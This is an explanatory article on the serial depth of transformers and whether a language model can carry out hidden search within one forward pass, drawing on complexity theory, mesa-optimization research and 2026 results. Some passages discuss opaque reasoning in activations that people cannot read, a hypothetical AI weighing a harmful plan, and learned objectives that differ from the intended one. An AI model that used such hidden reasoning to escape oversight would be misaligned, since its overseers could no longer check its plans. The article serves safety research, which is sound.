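# Serial depth and internal search: how much step-by-step computation a neural network can do before it writes anything down

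## Why the number of steps in a row matters for search

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. The transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, has limited serial depth because it passes every input, easy or hard, through the same stack of layers before producing an output. This limit interests AI safety researchers because it affects search, the process of deciding what to do by generating options and comparing them. A model can search in written reasoning, which people can read, or in its activations, the numbers that flow through the network as it runs, which leave no text to read. How much hidden search a network can do depends on how many steps it can perform in a row and how many the search needs.

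### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and keeps one vector for each position in the text. Each layer then updates these vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, the network computes for each position how much weight to give to every earlier position, and adds in a weighted sum of information from those positions. This lets the vector for "it" take on information about the noun that "it" stands for. In the feed-forward stage, the network transforms each position's vector separately. The next layer repeats both stages on the updated vectors, using its own weights. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine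 the next token.

One such run, from the input to the next output token, is called a forward pass. The model makes one pass for every token it writes, each time taking as input all the text so far, including the tokens it has just written. Models do not have very many layers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the safety group Redwood Research counts 26 layers in Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, and 61 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese one. It also found that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years.

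Each layer updates all positions at once, using the values from the previous layer. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) applies this to a network that keeps a running count, adding one at each token and handing the tally to the next position. Position 6 cannot use the value a layer computes at position 5 until the next layer, so each handoff takes a layer, and a text of 500 tokens would need at least 499 layers, more than any language model has. But counting itself does not require these handoffs, because attention can draw on all 500 positions at once. Arguments about search face the same difficulty, because showing that a particular method needs many steps does not establish whether the problem does.

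### Total work and steps in a row

Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, however they are arranged. A single clerk who adds each number to a running total performs 1,023 steps in a row. If 512 clerks each add one pair at the same time, 512 sums remain. In the next round, 256 clerks add those sums in pairs, and after ten rounds one number remains. The clerks still perform 1,023 additions in total, but they need only 10 steps in a row. In general, adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions and, with enough clerks, about log₂ n rounds.

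The compute of a forward pass is its total number of operations, and its serial depth is the number of rounds. A chip that runs thousands of multiplications at once gets through a wide computation quickly, but it has to do the steps of a long chain one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use the same tree of additions to work out how deep real networks are, since a layer consists largely of very long sums. By this measure a single layer contains many elementary steps, so the number of layers is a convenient but rough guide to serial depth.

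The shortcut works for addition because grouping the numbers differently doesn't change the sum. Many other chains of steps also have a shortcut, though sometimes not an obvious one. For others, nobody knows of any. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, studies which problems have shortcuts.

### What a search can do side by side

A small game shows where search falls between these cases. A player has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 9, 8 and 1 to the player, the replies to B lead to 5, 6 and 4, and the replies to C lead to 7, 2 and 3. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, which leaves 1 after A, 4 after B and 2 after C. The player should therefore choose B, even though A has the best average. The branching diagram of all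 these moves and replies is called a game tree.

Much of this work can happen in parallel. Nine evaluators could score the nine final positions at once, and three more could then find the worst reply to each move. But the stages must happen in order, because choosing between A, B and C requires the three worst cases, and finding those requires the scores.

The difficulty of exhaustive search lies mostly in the total number of operations, because looking further ahead makes the tree much wider and only a little deeper. With ten moves available at every turn, looking six turns ahead leads to a million final positions. Generating them takes six rounds, and scoring them takes one more if each score comes from a single operation. Picking the best or worst of ten takes four rounds of pairwise comparison, so carrying the values back up through six turns takes 24. The longest chain is therefore 31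 steps, while the whole search takes well over a million operations. In a real network, each of these steps, especially the scoring, might take several layers.

For that reason hardly any practical program searches exhaustively. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes a pattern shared by methods such as A\*, which finds routes, and Monte Carlo tree search, which chess and Go programs use. They generate some candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow down where to look next. This saves a lot of work, but it also makes the search serial, because no round of narrowing can start before the previous one has finished. Redwood Research similarly argues that an AI system with a harmful plan could weigh many strategies in parallel but would still have to develop and revise any particular one serially.

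A chess puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) is a less artificial case. White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then checkmates with a rook. The knight move is good only because of the checkmate two moves later. A player can find the move by looking ahead, but one who has met the pattern many times might just recognise it. An onlooker who saw only the move could not tell which had happened, so Jenner and colleagues had to examine the inside of a chess network. In certain positions, they found signs of look-ahead within one pass through its 15 layers.

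### Optimizers inside trained networks

The terms used to discuss hidden search come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual training method, fits this definition because it gradually adjusts a network's weights to improve its score on an objective the programmers chose. The paper calls it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also runs an optimization process, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta"). The mesa-optimizer's objective is a product of training and may differ from the one the programmers chose. For example, an agent that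 learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red may have acquired the objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A system can also produce good results without being an optimizer, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about learned systems in general, but a transformer has a fixed depth, which may not leave room for this sort of search inside a single forward pass. People who doubt that it does have given two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a network of limited depth may be unable to compute such a search. The second is that training may not favor one, even if the network could compute it.

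### The depth argument

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) contrasts two ways to arrive at a good action. A direct optimizer works out each answer afresh, as a chess program does when it builds a new tree of moves for every position. An amortized optimizer has learned from many solved cases a function that maps situations straight to answers, so most of the work is done in advance and each new answer takes little computation. Direct optimizers typically need many iterations, and Millidge argues that it is hard to build a powerful one in a network with a fixed-length forward pass, no recurrence (no way to feed its state back in) and no support for branching computations. NicholasKees and janus note that information in a transformer flows only from lower layers to higher ones, which strictly limits the number of serial steps behind any one prediction. Brown-Cohen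 and colleagues add support from complexity theory. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, which suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

A cap on depth limits how much a network can search but does not rule search out, so the argument needs an estimate of how many steps a worrying search would take. One commenter on Millidge's essay considered it overconfident for roughly this reason. The idea that direct optimization needs iteration comes from graph search, and nobody knows whether the large space of feed-forward networks contains optimizers that work in some other way. NicholasKees and janus also point out that people rarely search by listing complete solutions. A chess master treats a familiar group of pawns as one unit and looks for threats that any plan must deal with, and each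 of these habits eliminates many possibilities in one step. A network that has learned good abstractions might get further in 60 layers than a textbook search algorithm in 60 steps. Millidge also expresses considerable uncertainty, and expects that larger networks or new architectures could change the assessment.

The cap also applies only to one pass. When a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back in, results from the last layer re-enter at the first, so the chain of steps can continue. Millidge therefore treats an optimizer that fits within one pass and an optimizer spread over many passes as different possibilities.

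### The cost argument

The other argument is that even if a search could fit in the network, training would not favour it. This began as a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, who had argued for expecting mesa-optimizers on the grounds that training tends to prefer simple solutions and a search procedure is a compact way to encode complicated behaviour. For example, listing every turn of the route through a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes is short. If training rewards short descriptions, it might produce the general method even when it has only ever used one maze.

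*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, disputes the inference from "simple" to "short". Human programmers value short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead tunes a computation whose size is already fixed, which the essay pictures as at most 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, so a shorter program gains little. A search uses operations and memory on candidates that it will reject, and the network could have used those resources to run a better policy (a direct rule from situations to actions). On this view, training should mostly produce large collections of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expected a penalty on running time to push in this direction, because it would favor working out useful heuristics during training over leaving the optimization to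 the trained model.

The transformer's structure further weakens the argument based on search's compactness. Ordinary code can call the same evaluation routine a thousand times. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so, as NicholasKees and janus observe, a network that needs to evaluate positions at five successive stages has to learn the evaluation five times. This repetition makes search less compact.

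Still, the argument that search takes more computation than heuristics only describes what is usually true. The essay gives randomly generated mazes as an exception, because they have few regularities that a fast heuristic could exploit. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the essay's picture of search as a process that scores large numbers of candidates. He counts any general method of problem-solving as search, and holds that general-purpose heuristics let it use far less computation than brute enumeration. The dispute is partly about the definition of search and partly an empirical disagreement about how much computation good heuristics save. The narrower definition is more useful for asking what fits inside a forward pass, so "internal search" here means that a network generates and compares candidate actions or paths in its activations without writing them out.

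The argument from depth and the argument from total computation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same search. The exhaustive six-turn search above has a chain of only 31 steps, so depth might not rule it out, but it needs a million evaluations for one choice, which counts heavily against it. Following a single forced line of play for 500 moves takes very little computation per move, so the total is hardly an objection, but if each position depends on the one before, the chain is far too long for 61 layers. A change of architecture can also affect the two arguments differently. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network able to store intermediate results and return to them would be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, because its computation would no longer have to end at the first output. This ability removes the cap on depth, but the network still has to perform all the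 operations.

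## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

To prove that a fixed number of layers cannot carry out a search, complexity theorists must rule out every shortcut like the one that lets a network count without passing a tally along. They can seldom do this for individual problems, so they group problems into classes and prove that certain problems are the hardest in their class. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in one of the lowest classes. Most of the known limits on search within one forward pass follow from this theorem.

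### Six classes of problem

A circuit, in this theory, is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes some bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size corresponds to compute, and depth to serial depth. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families that have one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

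| Class | What suffices to solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with threshold gates, which test whether at least k of their inputs are 1 | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows as log n, with at most two inputs to a gate | What is the value of a formula such as (1 and 0) or (1 and 1)? |
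| L | A program whose working memory grows only as log n | Does a path join two nodes of a graph with two-way edges? |
| NL | The same memory, for a program that may guess and needs only one lucky run to answer yes | Does a path join two nodes of a graph with one-way edges? |
| TC1 | Circuits like those of TC0, but with depth that grows as log n | What is the product of n matrices of whole numbers? |
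| P | A program whose running time is polynomial | What does a circuit put out, if its gates may feed many others? |

A program with memory of size log n, where n is the length of its input, can store the locations of a few places in that input, since 20 bits are enough to name one place among a million, but it doesn't have room for the list of every visited place that textbook search programs keep.

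The classes form a chain, in which ⊆ means "lies inside, or equals":

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ TC1 ⊆ P

The first inclusion holds because a tree of small gates, about log n deep, can do the same counting as one threshold gate. NL lies inside TC1 because each round of computation can double the length of the paths covered, so log n rounds are enough to find any path. Nobody has proved that any two neighbours in the chain differ, or even that TC0 differs from P. If TC0 and P were the same class, every problem with a fast program would have a solution of constant depth.

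### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal make two main assumptions. The number of layers, d, stays the same however long the input is, and each position's vector uses at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. Such a vector can point to a few other positions but can't hold a copy of the whole text. Real hardware is more limited, because it stores each number in 16 or 32 bits regardless of the text's length.

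The proof uses a lookup table. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can hold the answer to every one. The first level of the circuit negates the input bits. The second has an AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only for that input. The third has an OR gate for each bit of the answer, connected to the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, the table has a million rows, but the circuit is only three levels deep, no matter how complicated the function is.

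One layer of the transformer then becomes a circuit in five stages:

1. For every pair of positions at once, a lookup table works out the attention score from the two vectors. This takes three levels.
2. Each position adds up its n scores. A lookup table of polynomial size can't do this, because the n scores together contain far more than log n bits. Threshold gates can add n numbers, with the usual rounding, in a constant number of levels, which the proof calls d⊕.
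3. Lookup tables divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the other position's vector, in three more levels.
4. A second sum, again of depth d⊕, combines the weighted vectors.
5. A last lookup table carries out the feed-forward stage in three levels.

Each layer therefore takes 9 + 2d⊕ levels. Three more levels at the start turn tokens into vectors, so the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. A longer text needs a wider circuit, but the depth does not depend on the text's length.

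If the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, their designer can build in the answers, even to questions that no program can decide. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a single program with log n memory can print the right circuit for any n. Theorists call such a family of circuits uniform, and the chain of classes above refers to uniform families. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) later proved the result for a stricter kind of uniformity, in which the program has only log n time to run.

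The argument uses almost nothing about attention except the number of bits involved, so a different formula for the attention scores, or better training, would not remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit. Their theorem does not apply to chain of thought, where the model reads its own output back in. It also does not show that a transformer can compute everything in TC0, though *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) showed that it can if the input includes enough blank tokens.

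### What follows for search

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a TC0 circuit. If the class is larger than TC0, no fixed-depth transformer can solve a complete problem at every input length, because that would put the whole class inside TC0. Four kinds of search are complete for classes in the chain.

Undirected reachability, where every edge works in both directions, is complete for L. It corresponds to searching a space in which every move can be undone, such as the positions of a sliding-tile puzzle. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer solves it depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ L. If moves can't be undone, the edges are one-way and the problem is complete for NL, so the claim depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NL.

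Looking ahead in a game that ends in a win or a loss means evaluating an and/or tree. A node is an OR on the player's turn, because one winning move is enough, and an AND on the opponent's turn, because every reply must still lead to a win for the player. When the input spells out the whole tree as a formula, the problem is complete for NC1, so the impossibility result rests on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. The result applies to the problem of evaluating trees of every depth. For any fixed number of turns, a circuit can use one level of gates per turn, so the result does not rule out a search that looks six turns ahead.

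Planning becomes harder when actions have uncertain results. A Markov decision process is a set of states and actions, with a probability for each outcome of an action and a reward for each step. The planner has to decide whether any policy earns at least a given average reward. The standard method calculates the value of every state at the final step, then works backward one step at a time, so each round needs the results of the previous one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is complete for P, whether the process stops after a set number of steps or runs forever. A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot solve it if TC0 ≠ P. They also showed that the problem is easy to solve in parallel if every action has only one possible result. A planner can then find the two halves of a route separately and join them, whereas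 under uncertainty the best action now may depend on the values of many possible futures.

Some of these conjectures are safer than others. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from every class further up the chain, so proving that one separation would establish all four impossibilities. TC0 ≠ P is the safest conjecture, because it could be true even if TC0 equals NL. The impossibility of planning under uncertainty is therefore the most secure of the four, and the impossibility of evaluating game trees is the least secure.

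### Limits that need no conjecture

In all four problems, the input lists every state or position. A planner more often gets a set of rules. It might have 50 facts that can each be true or false, which gives about 10^15 possible states, and actions that require some facts and change others. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE is provably larger than L, which contains TC0, so fixed-depth transformers cannot solve this kind of planning problem, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal include it in their list of impossible problems. The result has little to do with depth in particular, because some of these problems have no solution shorter than an exponential number of steps, and probably no fast program solves them in general.

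Transformers also cannot compute the permanent, a sum over all the ways of pairing the rows of a matrix with its columns. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that strictly uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* places transformers in that version of TC0.

Other proofs do not need the conjecture because they assume a weaker network. Merrill and Sabharwal describe earlier work by Hahn (2020) and by Hao and colleagues (2022) on hard attention, in which each position copies from the single best match instead of taking a weighted average. Such a transformer falls within AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates, which provably cannot decide whether most of the input bits are 1. That problem can be reduced to reachability and to formula evaluation, so a fixed-depth transformer with hard attention cannot solve those problems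 either. Real transformers, however, average over positions, which lets them count.

Another approach is to measure how much information can reach the position that has to answer. Suppose a prompt lists each employee's manager and each manager's home city, then asks where Ana's manager lives. A network with one layer can look up Ana's manager, but it has to read the second list at the same time, before the result of that lookup is available. What the final position collects from the second list must therefore be enough to answer for any manager. If that list has 6,000 entries, each naming one of 6,000 cities, it contains about 75,000 bits, more than the roughly 65,000 that fit in a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) turns this reasoning into a theorem and proves that one layer must make errors on randomly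 chosen lists, so the failure is not limited to a few contrived inputs.

With a second layer, the network can find the manager first and then the city, so showing the limits of deeper networks requires longer chains of questions. *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies decoders, in which each position has access only to earlier ones, as in current language models. It proves that a decoder with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L lookups unless its width grows as a power of n, while a far smaller network with L + 1 layers can. The proof models each layer as a round of short messages between positions, and shows that after every round the messages still fail to distinguish some inputs with different answers.

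Chen, Peng and Wu could avoid the open questions about TC0 because they limit the width, while a TC0 circuit may be as large as any polynomial. But the power of n in their theorem shrinks quickly as L grows, so for a network of 60 layers and a text of realistic length, the minimum width it gives is trivially small. The theorem shows that depth matters however many layers a network has, but it doesn't show that any current model is too shallow for a particular task.

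### The proofs of October and November 2026

Much of the rest still depends on whether TC0 equals NC1. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. That status needs checking, because AI systems settled many problems in complexity theory in the following months.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had found a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis says that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm is faster than that for large enough n and also refutes SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis.

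Some claims about transformers did depend on SETH. Comparing every token with every other takes time proportional to n². *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) proved that if SETH holds, no algorithm can do much better, even approximately, once the numbers entering attention are large enough. The proof is still valid, but because SETH is false, it no longer gives a reason to think that attention needs quadratic time, although SETH's failure doesn't by itself provide a faster algorithm.

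The claims about depth do not depend on either hypothesis. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the total time needed to solve a problem that probably has no fast algorithm. Reachability, formula evaluation and planning in a fully listed Markov decision process all have fast algorithms, and the open question is whether a constant number of parallel rounds could replace their many steps. A somewhat faster exponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not affect that question.

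In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, differ. This means that no polynomial-size circuit that adds and multiplies numbers can compute the permanent. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than circuits on bits, so the theorem doesn't separate the corresponding Boolean classes. He also says that the proof methods don't extend to those classes.

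Another November result, in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of checking that no item in a list occurs twice. No bound on the size of circuits for this problem can show that anything lies outside TC0, because the problem is itself in TC0. A circuit can compare every pair of items at the same time and then combine the results, which takes constant depth. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked translation of the bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. For a list of n bits, the circuit must have more than about n(log n)^η gates, for some η above zero. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, all earlier bounds for problems of this kind were linear.

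*TC0 wires* describes one way to prove a separation, which is to show that, for some fixed ε > 0, threshold circuits of every constant depth need at least n^(1+ε) wires to evaluate formulas. The best bound of this sort is for parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. At depth d, parity requires n^(1+2.41^(−d)) wires, or about n^1.07 at depth 3 and n^1.0002 at depth 10. The exponent approaches 1 as the depth grows, whereas a separation needs it to stay above 1 by a fixed amount. A deeper obstacle is that most known methods would also yield an efficient test for distinguishing functions computed by small circuits from random functions. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, TC0 circuits can compute functions that no such test can distinguish from random ones.

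*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October papers. One shows that random bits do not help programs with log n memory, but none separates TC0 from NC1. The November results above do not separate them either, so whether the two classes differ appears to be still open in early December 2026.

P versus NP is also open. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody has a good approach to it. A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson had written that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was near. Such a proof would show that fixed-depth transformers can't solve 3-SAT, because TC0 lies inside P. It would not change what is known about reachability and game trees.

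### Finite inputs and typical cases

A constant-depth circuit can have any depth, as long as that depth doesn't grow with the input. For inputs of any given length, a fixed depth is enough to solve a problem, and a given network may have that many layers. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore warn that their results don't rule out real transformers solving these problems on short inputs. How short depends on the problem and the network's depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a construction in which 32 layers are enough to decide undirected reachability in any graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion nodes, far more than fit in a prompt. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

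A theorem about all sufficiently long inputs can have no effect on any input that exists. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The limits on transformers start to matter at much shorter input lengths, at least for small networks, but the TC0 theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail.

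The results from TC0 also concern exact answers in the worst case. For reachability, the worst case has long paths. In a social network, short chains of acquaintances connect most people, so a search that stops after six or seven links will nearly always be right, and a fixed number of layers can carry it out. Fortnow similarly notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with neural networks that handle the cases people care about. A model that does well on ordinary planning problems therefore doesn't contradict the theory. If the conjectures hold, the model can't have learned a procedure that stays correct in one pass however long the required chain becomes.

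## How many layers a given search needs

A network can follow a path by taking one step in each layer or by joining stretches of the path it has already worked out. Suppose a prompt lists, in scrambled order, eight one-way edges that lead from A through B, C, D, E, F, G and H to I, and the network has to report where the path from A ends.

A network that takes one step per layer keeps track of a single node. The first layer looks up the edge out of A and finds B, the second looks up the edge out of B and finds C, and the eighth reaches I. After L layers, the network has followed L edges.

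To join paths, the network stores a pointer for every node, which initially points to the next node on the path. In each layer, every node replaces its pointer with the pointer of the node it points to. For example, A starts out pointing to B, and B to C, so after the first layer A points to C.

| Layers completed | One step per layer | Joining paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at A | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
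| 1 | at B | A→C, B→D, C→E, D→F, E→G, F→H, G→I |
| 2 | at C | A→E, B→F, C→G, D→H, E→I |
| 3 | at D | A→I |
| 8 | at I | |

After L layers, a pointer can span 2^L edges, so 20 layers can cover about a million edges instead of 20. This requires extra work. The three layers in the table make 13 joins, but the answer depends on only seven. The network can't skip the other six because a scrambled list doesn't show which nodes lie an even number of steps from A. If a node leads to hundreds of others, the network also has to store a set of reachable nodes instead of a single pointer, which adds more work.

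### Chains of lookups

A text can contain such a path. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the letter after the previous a is b. That is one hop. The letter after the previous b is c, which makes two hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Six layers are enough for 16 hops, and 11 are enough for 1,000. The transformer needs only one attention head (one attention computation) per layer, and its width does not grow with k. The proof lets the network apply any function to each position's vector between attention stages, so one layer in the proof may correspond to several in a real transformer.

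Training can find such solutions. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on 100-letter texts, with up to 16 hops. The four-layer network did well up to four hops, the five-layer network up to eight and the six-layer network up to 16. The attention patterns matched the intermediate pointers that the proof uses.

Joining paths works because attention lets a position read from any earlier one. A recurrent network instead reads the text in order and carries a summary of limited size from token to token. To follow k hops in a text of N tokens, it needs at least k layers unless its width is of order N/k⁶. This bound matters only for long texts and few hops. For ten hops in a million tokens, for example, N/k⁶ is 1.

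Some transformers can do better than doubling. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer in which each layer triples the reach. Suppose each node stores the set of nodes within r edges of it. Attention can match two nodes whose sets overlap, and such nodes can be up to 2r edges apart. It then copies the second node's set to the first, which adds another r edges, for a total reach of 3r. Two layers reach nine edges, enough for the path from A to I if its edges can be followed in both directions. Ye and colleagues proved that L layers handle every distance up to 3^L, and that no choice of nonnegative weights handles every graph with longer distances. The simplified network keeps each layer's output alongside all the earlier ones, so its width doubles with every layer and reaches 2^(L+1) × n numbers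 per node for a graph of n nodes. A related analysis, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), may explain why the networks that Sanford and colleagues trained had some success beyond the doubling range.

A network with enough layers for a search may still not learn the right method in training. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, and the networks predicted almost perfectly which nodes were connected. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they nearly always made at least one mistake, even though no distance in these graphs exceeds nine, which two layers can handle. The networks had learned to guess that two nodes with many neighbours are connected. Ye and colleagues attribute this habit to training graphs with distances too long for the network, where the guess improves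 predictions and joining paths does not. When the training data contained only graphs with distances the networks could handle, they learned the exact method.

### Why the depth probably has to grow

Sanford and colleagues derived their lower bound from a model of data centres called massively parallel computation. Many machines share the input, and each can hold only a small part of it in memory. In each round, every machine can perform any computation on what is in its own memory, then sends and receives no more words than that memory can hold. Time is measured by the number of rounds, regardless of how much each machine computes within them.

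A transformer with R + 1 layers can imitate R rounds, using attention to deliver the messages. The width it needs grows roughly as the fourth power of each machine's memory, so the result is useful only if that memory is small. Conversely, machines can imitate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. They use one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens to compute the attention score, and others to pass vectors between these. A lower bound on rounds is therefore also a lower bound on layers, up to a constant factor.

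The bound on rounds is a conjecture about a simple task, in which the machines must decide whether a graph is one cycle of N nodes or two cycles of N/2 nodes each. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so a short stretch of the graph doesn't show which case it is. Doubling solves the task in about log N rounds, and the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that no method can solve it in fewer, apart from a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers for k hops must grow in proportion to log k, provided that k grows as a power of the text's length (up to its square root) and the combined width of the attention heads grows more slowly than k. The conjecture that TC0 ≠ L implies only that no constant number of layers suffices for reachability, so depth could still grow far more slowly than log n.

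A proof seems distant. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains that proving that even one problem in P needs more than a constant number of rounds would also separate P from NC1. None of the results Fortnow lists from OpenAI's October papers settles the conjecture.

### Reachability in any graph

Merrill and Sabharwal describe a transformer that uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) to decide whether a path leads from one node to another in any graph of n nodes. The graph can have branches, and its edges can be one-way or two-way. The input has one token for each pair of nodes (i, j), which records whether an edge leads from i to j, followed by n³ blank tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j).

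The first 17 layers are preparation. Most of them work out which pair or triple each token stands for. The network then repeats two layers:

1. Each triple (i, k, j) checks the table for a known path from i to k and another from k to j.
2. Each pair (i, j) averages over its n triples. If the average is above zero, some midpoint k works, and the table now records a path from i to j.

Each repetition doubles the length of the paths in the table, and one last layer reads off the answer. The nine-node path from A to I would take 26 layers, 18 of them fixed overhead, while following one step per layer would take eight, so the construction uses fewer layers only on longer paths.

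Turned round, the formula guarantees that d layers are enough for any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. For d = 60 that is 2^20, or about a million nodes, and for d = 80 it is 2^30, or about 1.1 billion. (The figure of 2.1 billion given earlier for 80 layers leaves out a small allowance for rounding.)

These numbers cover only depth. The construction also needs blank tokens, about 10^18 for a graph of 2^20 nodes and about 10^27 for one of 2^30 nodes. In a prompt of a million tokens, it can handle at most 99 nodes, for which 32 layers are enough. For a 60-layer model, prompt length would therefore limit the size of the graph long before the number of layers did. The construction also requires pairs to read from triples that come later in the input, which the attention in current language models doesn't allow.

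Later versions of the result need just as many blank tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) extends it from reachability to every problem in NL, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) still uses about n³ blank tokens for reachability. Sanford and colleagues avoid the blank tokens when edges run in both directions. Their network's width grows as a small power of the graph's size, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the longest distance between connected nodes. Social networks would therefore need relatively few layers, because their distances are short, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants and so gives no actual layer count.

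Joining also works for sequences of actions. If a system has a small, fixed number of states, each action can be written as a table that lists the next state for each current one, and two tables combine into one table for both actions. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can track n such actions, or 41 layers for 500 actions. They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track shuffles of five objects. Doubling the length that the networks could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. This method does not shorten a line of 500 chess moves, because the table would need an entry for every possible board.

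### Where joining stops working

If every rule has one premise, as in "if A, then B", a proof is a path, so deduction can be split in half and joined again. If rules can have two premises, as in "if A and B, then C", deciding what follows is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that depth proportional to log n is then not enough unless P equals NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most some power of log n. The same limit applies to planning under uncertainty, which is also complete for P.

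Games are harder to split because the two players want opposite things. *Automatic Generation of Alternative Starting Positions for Simple Traditional Board Games* (2014) defines a depth-k minimax search as one that builds the tree of moves down to depth k and evaluates it from the bottom up. Minima and maxima alternate, as in the small game with three moves and three replies, and each round needs the values from the round below. Until the bottom half of the tree is finished, the top half is only a rule for turning thousands of possible scores into one. Doubling would save little here anyway, because the depth of a game tree is already about the logarithm of its size.

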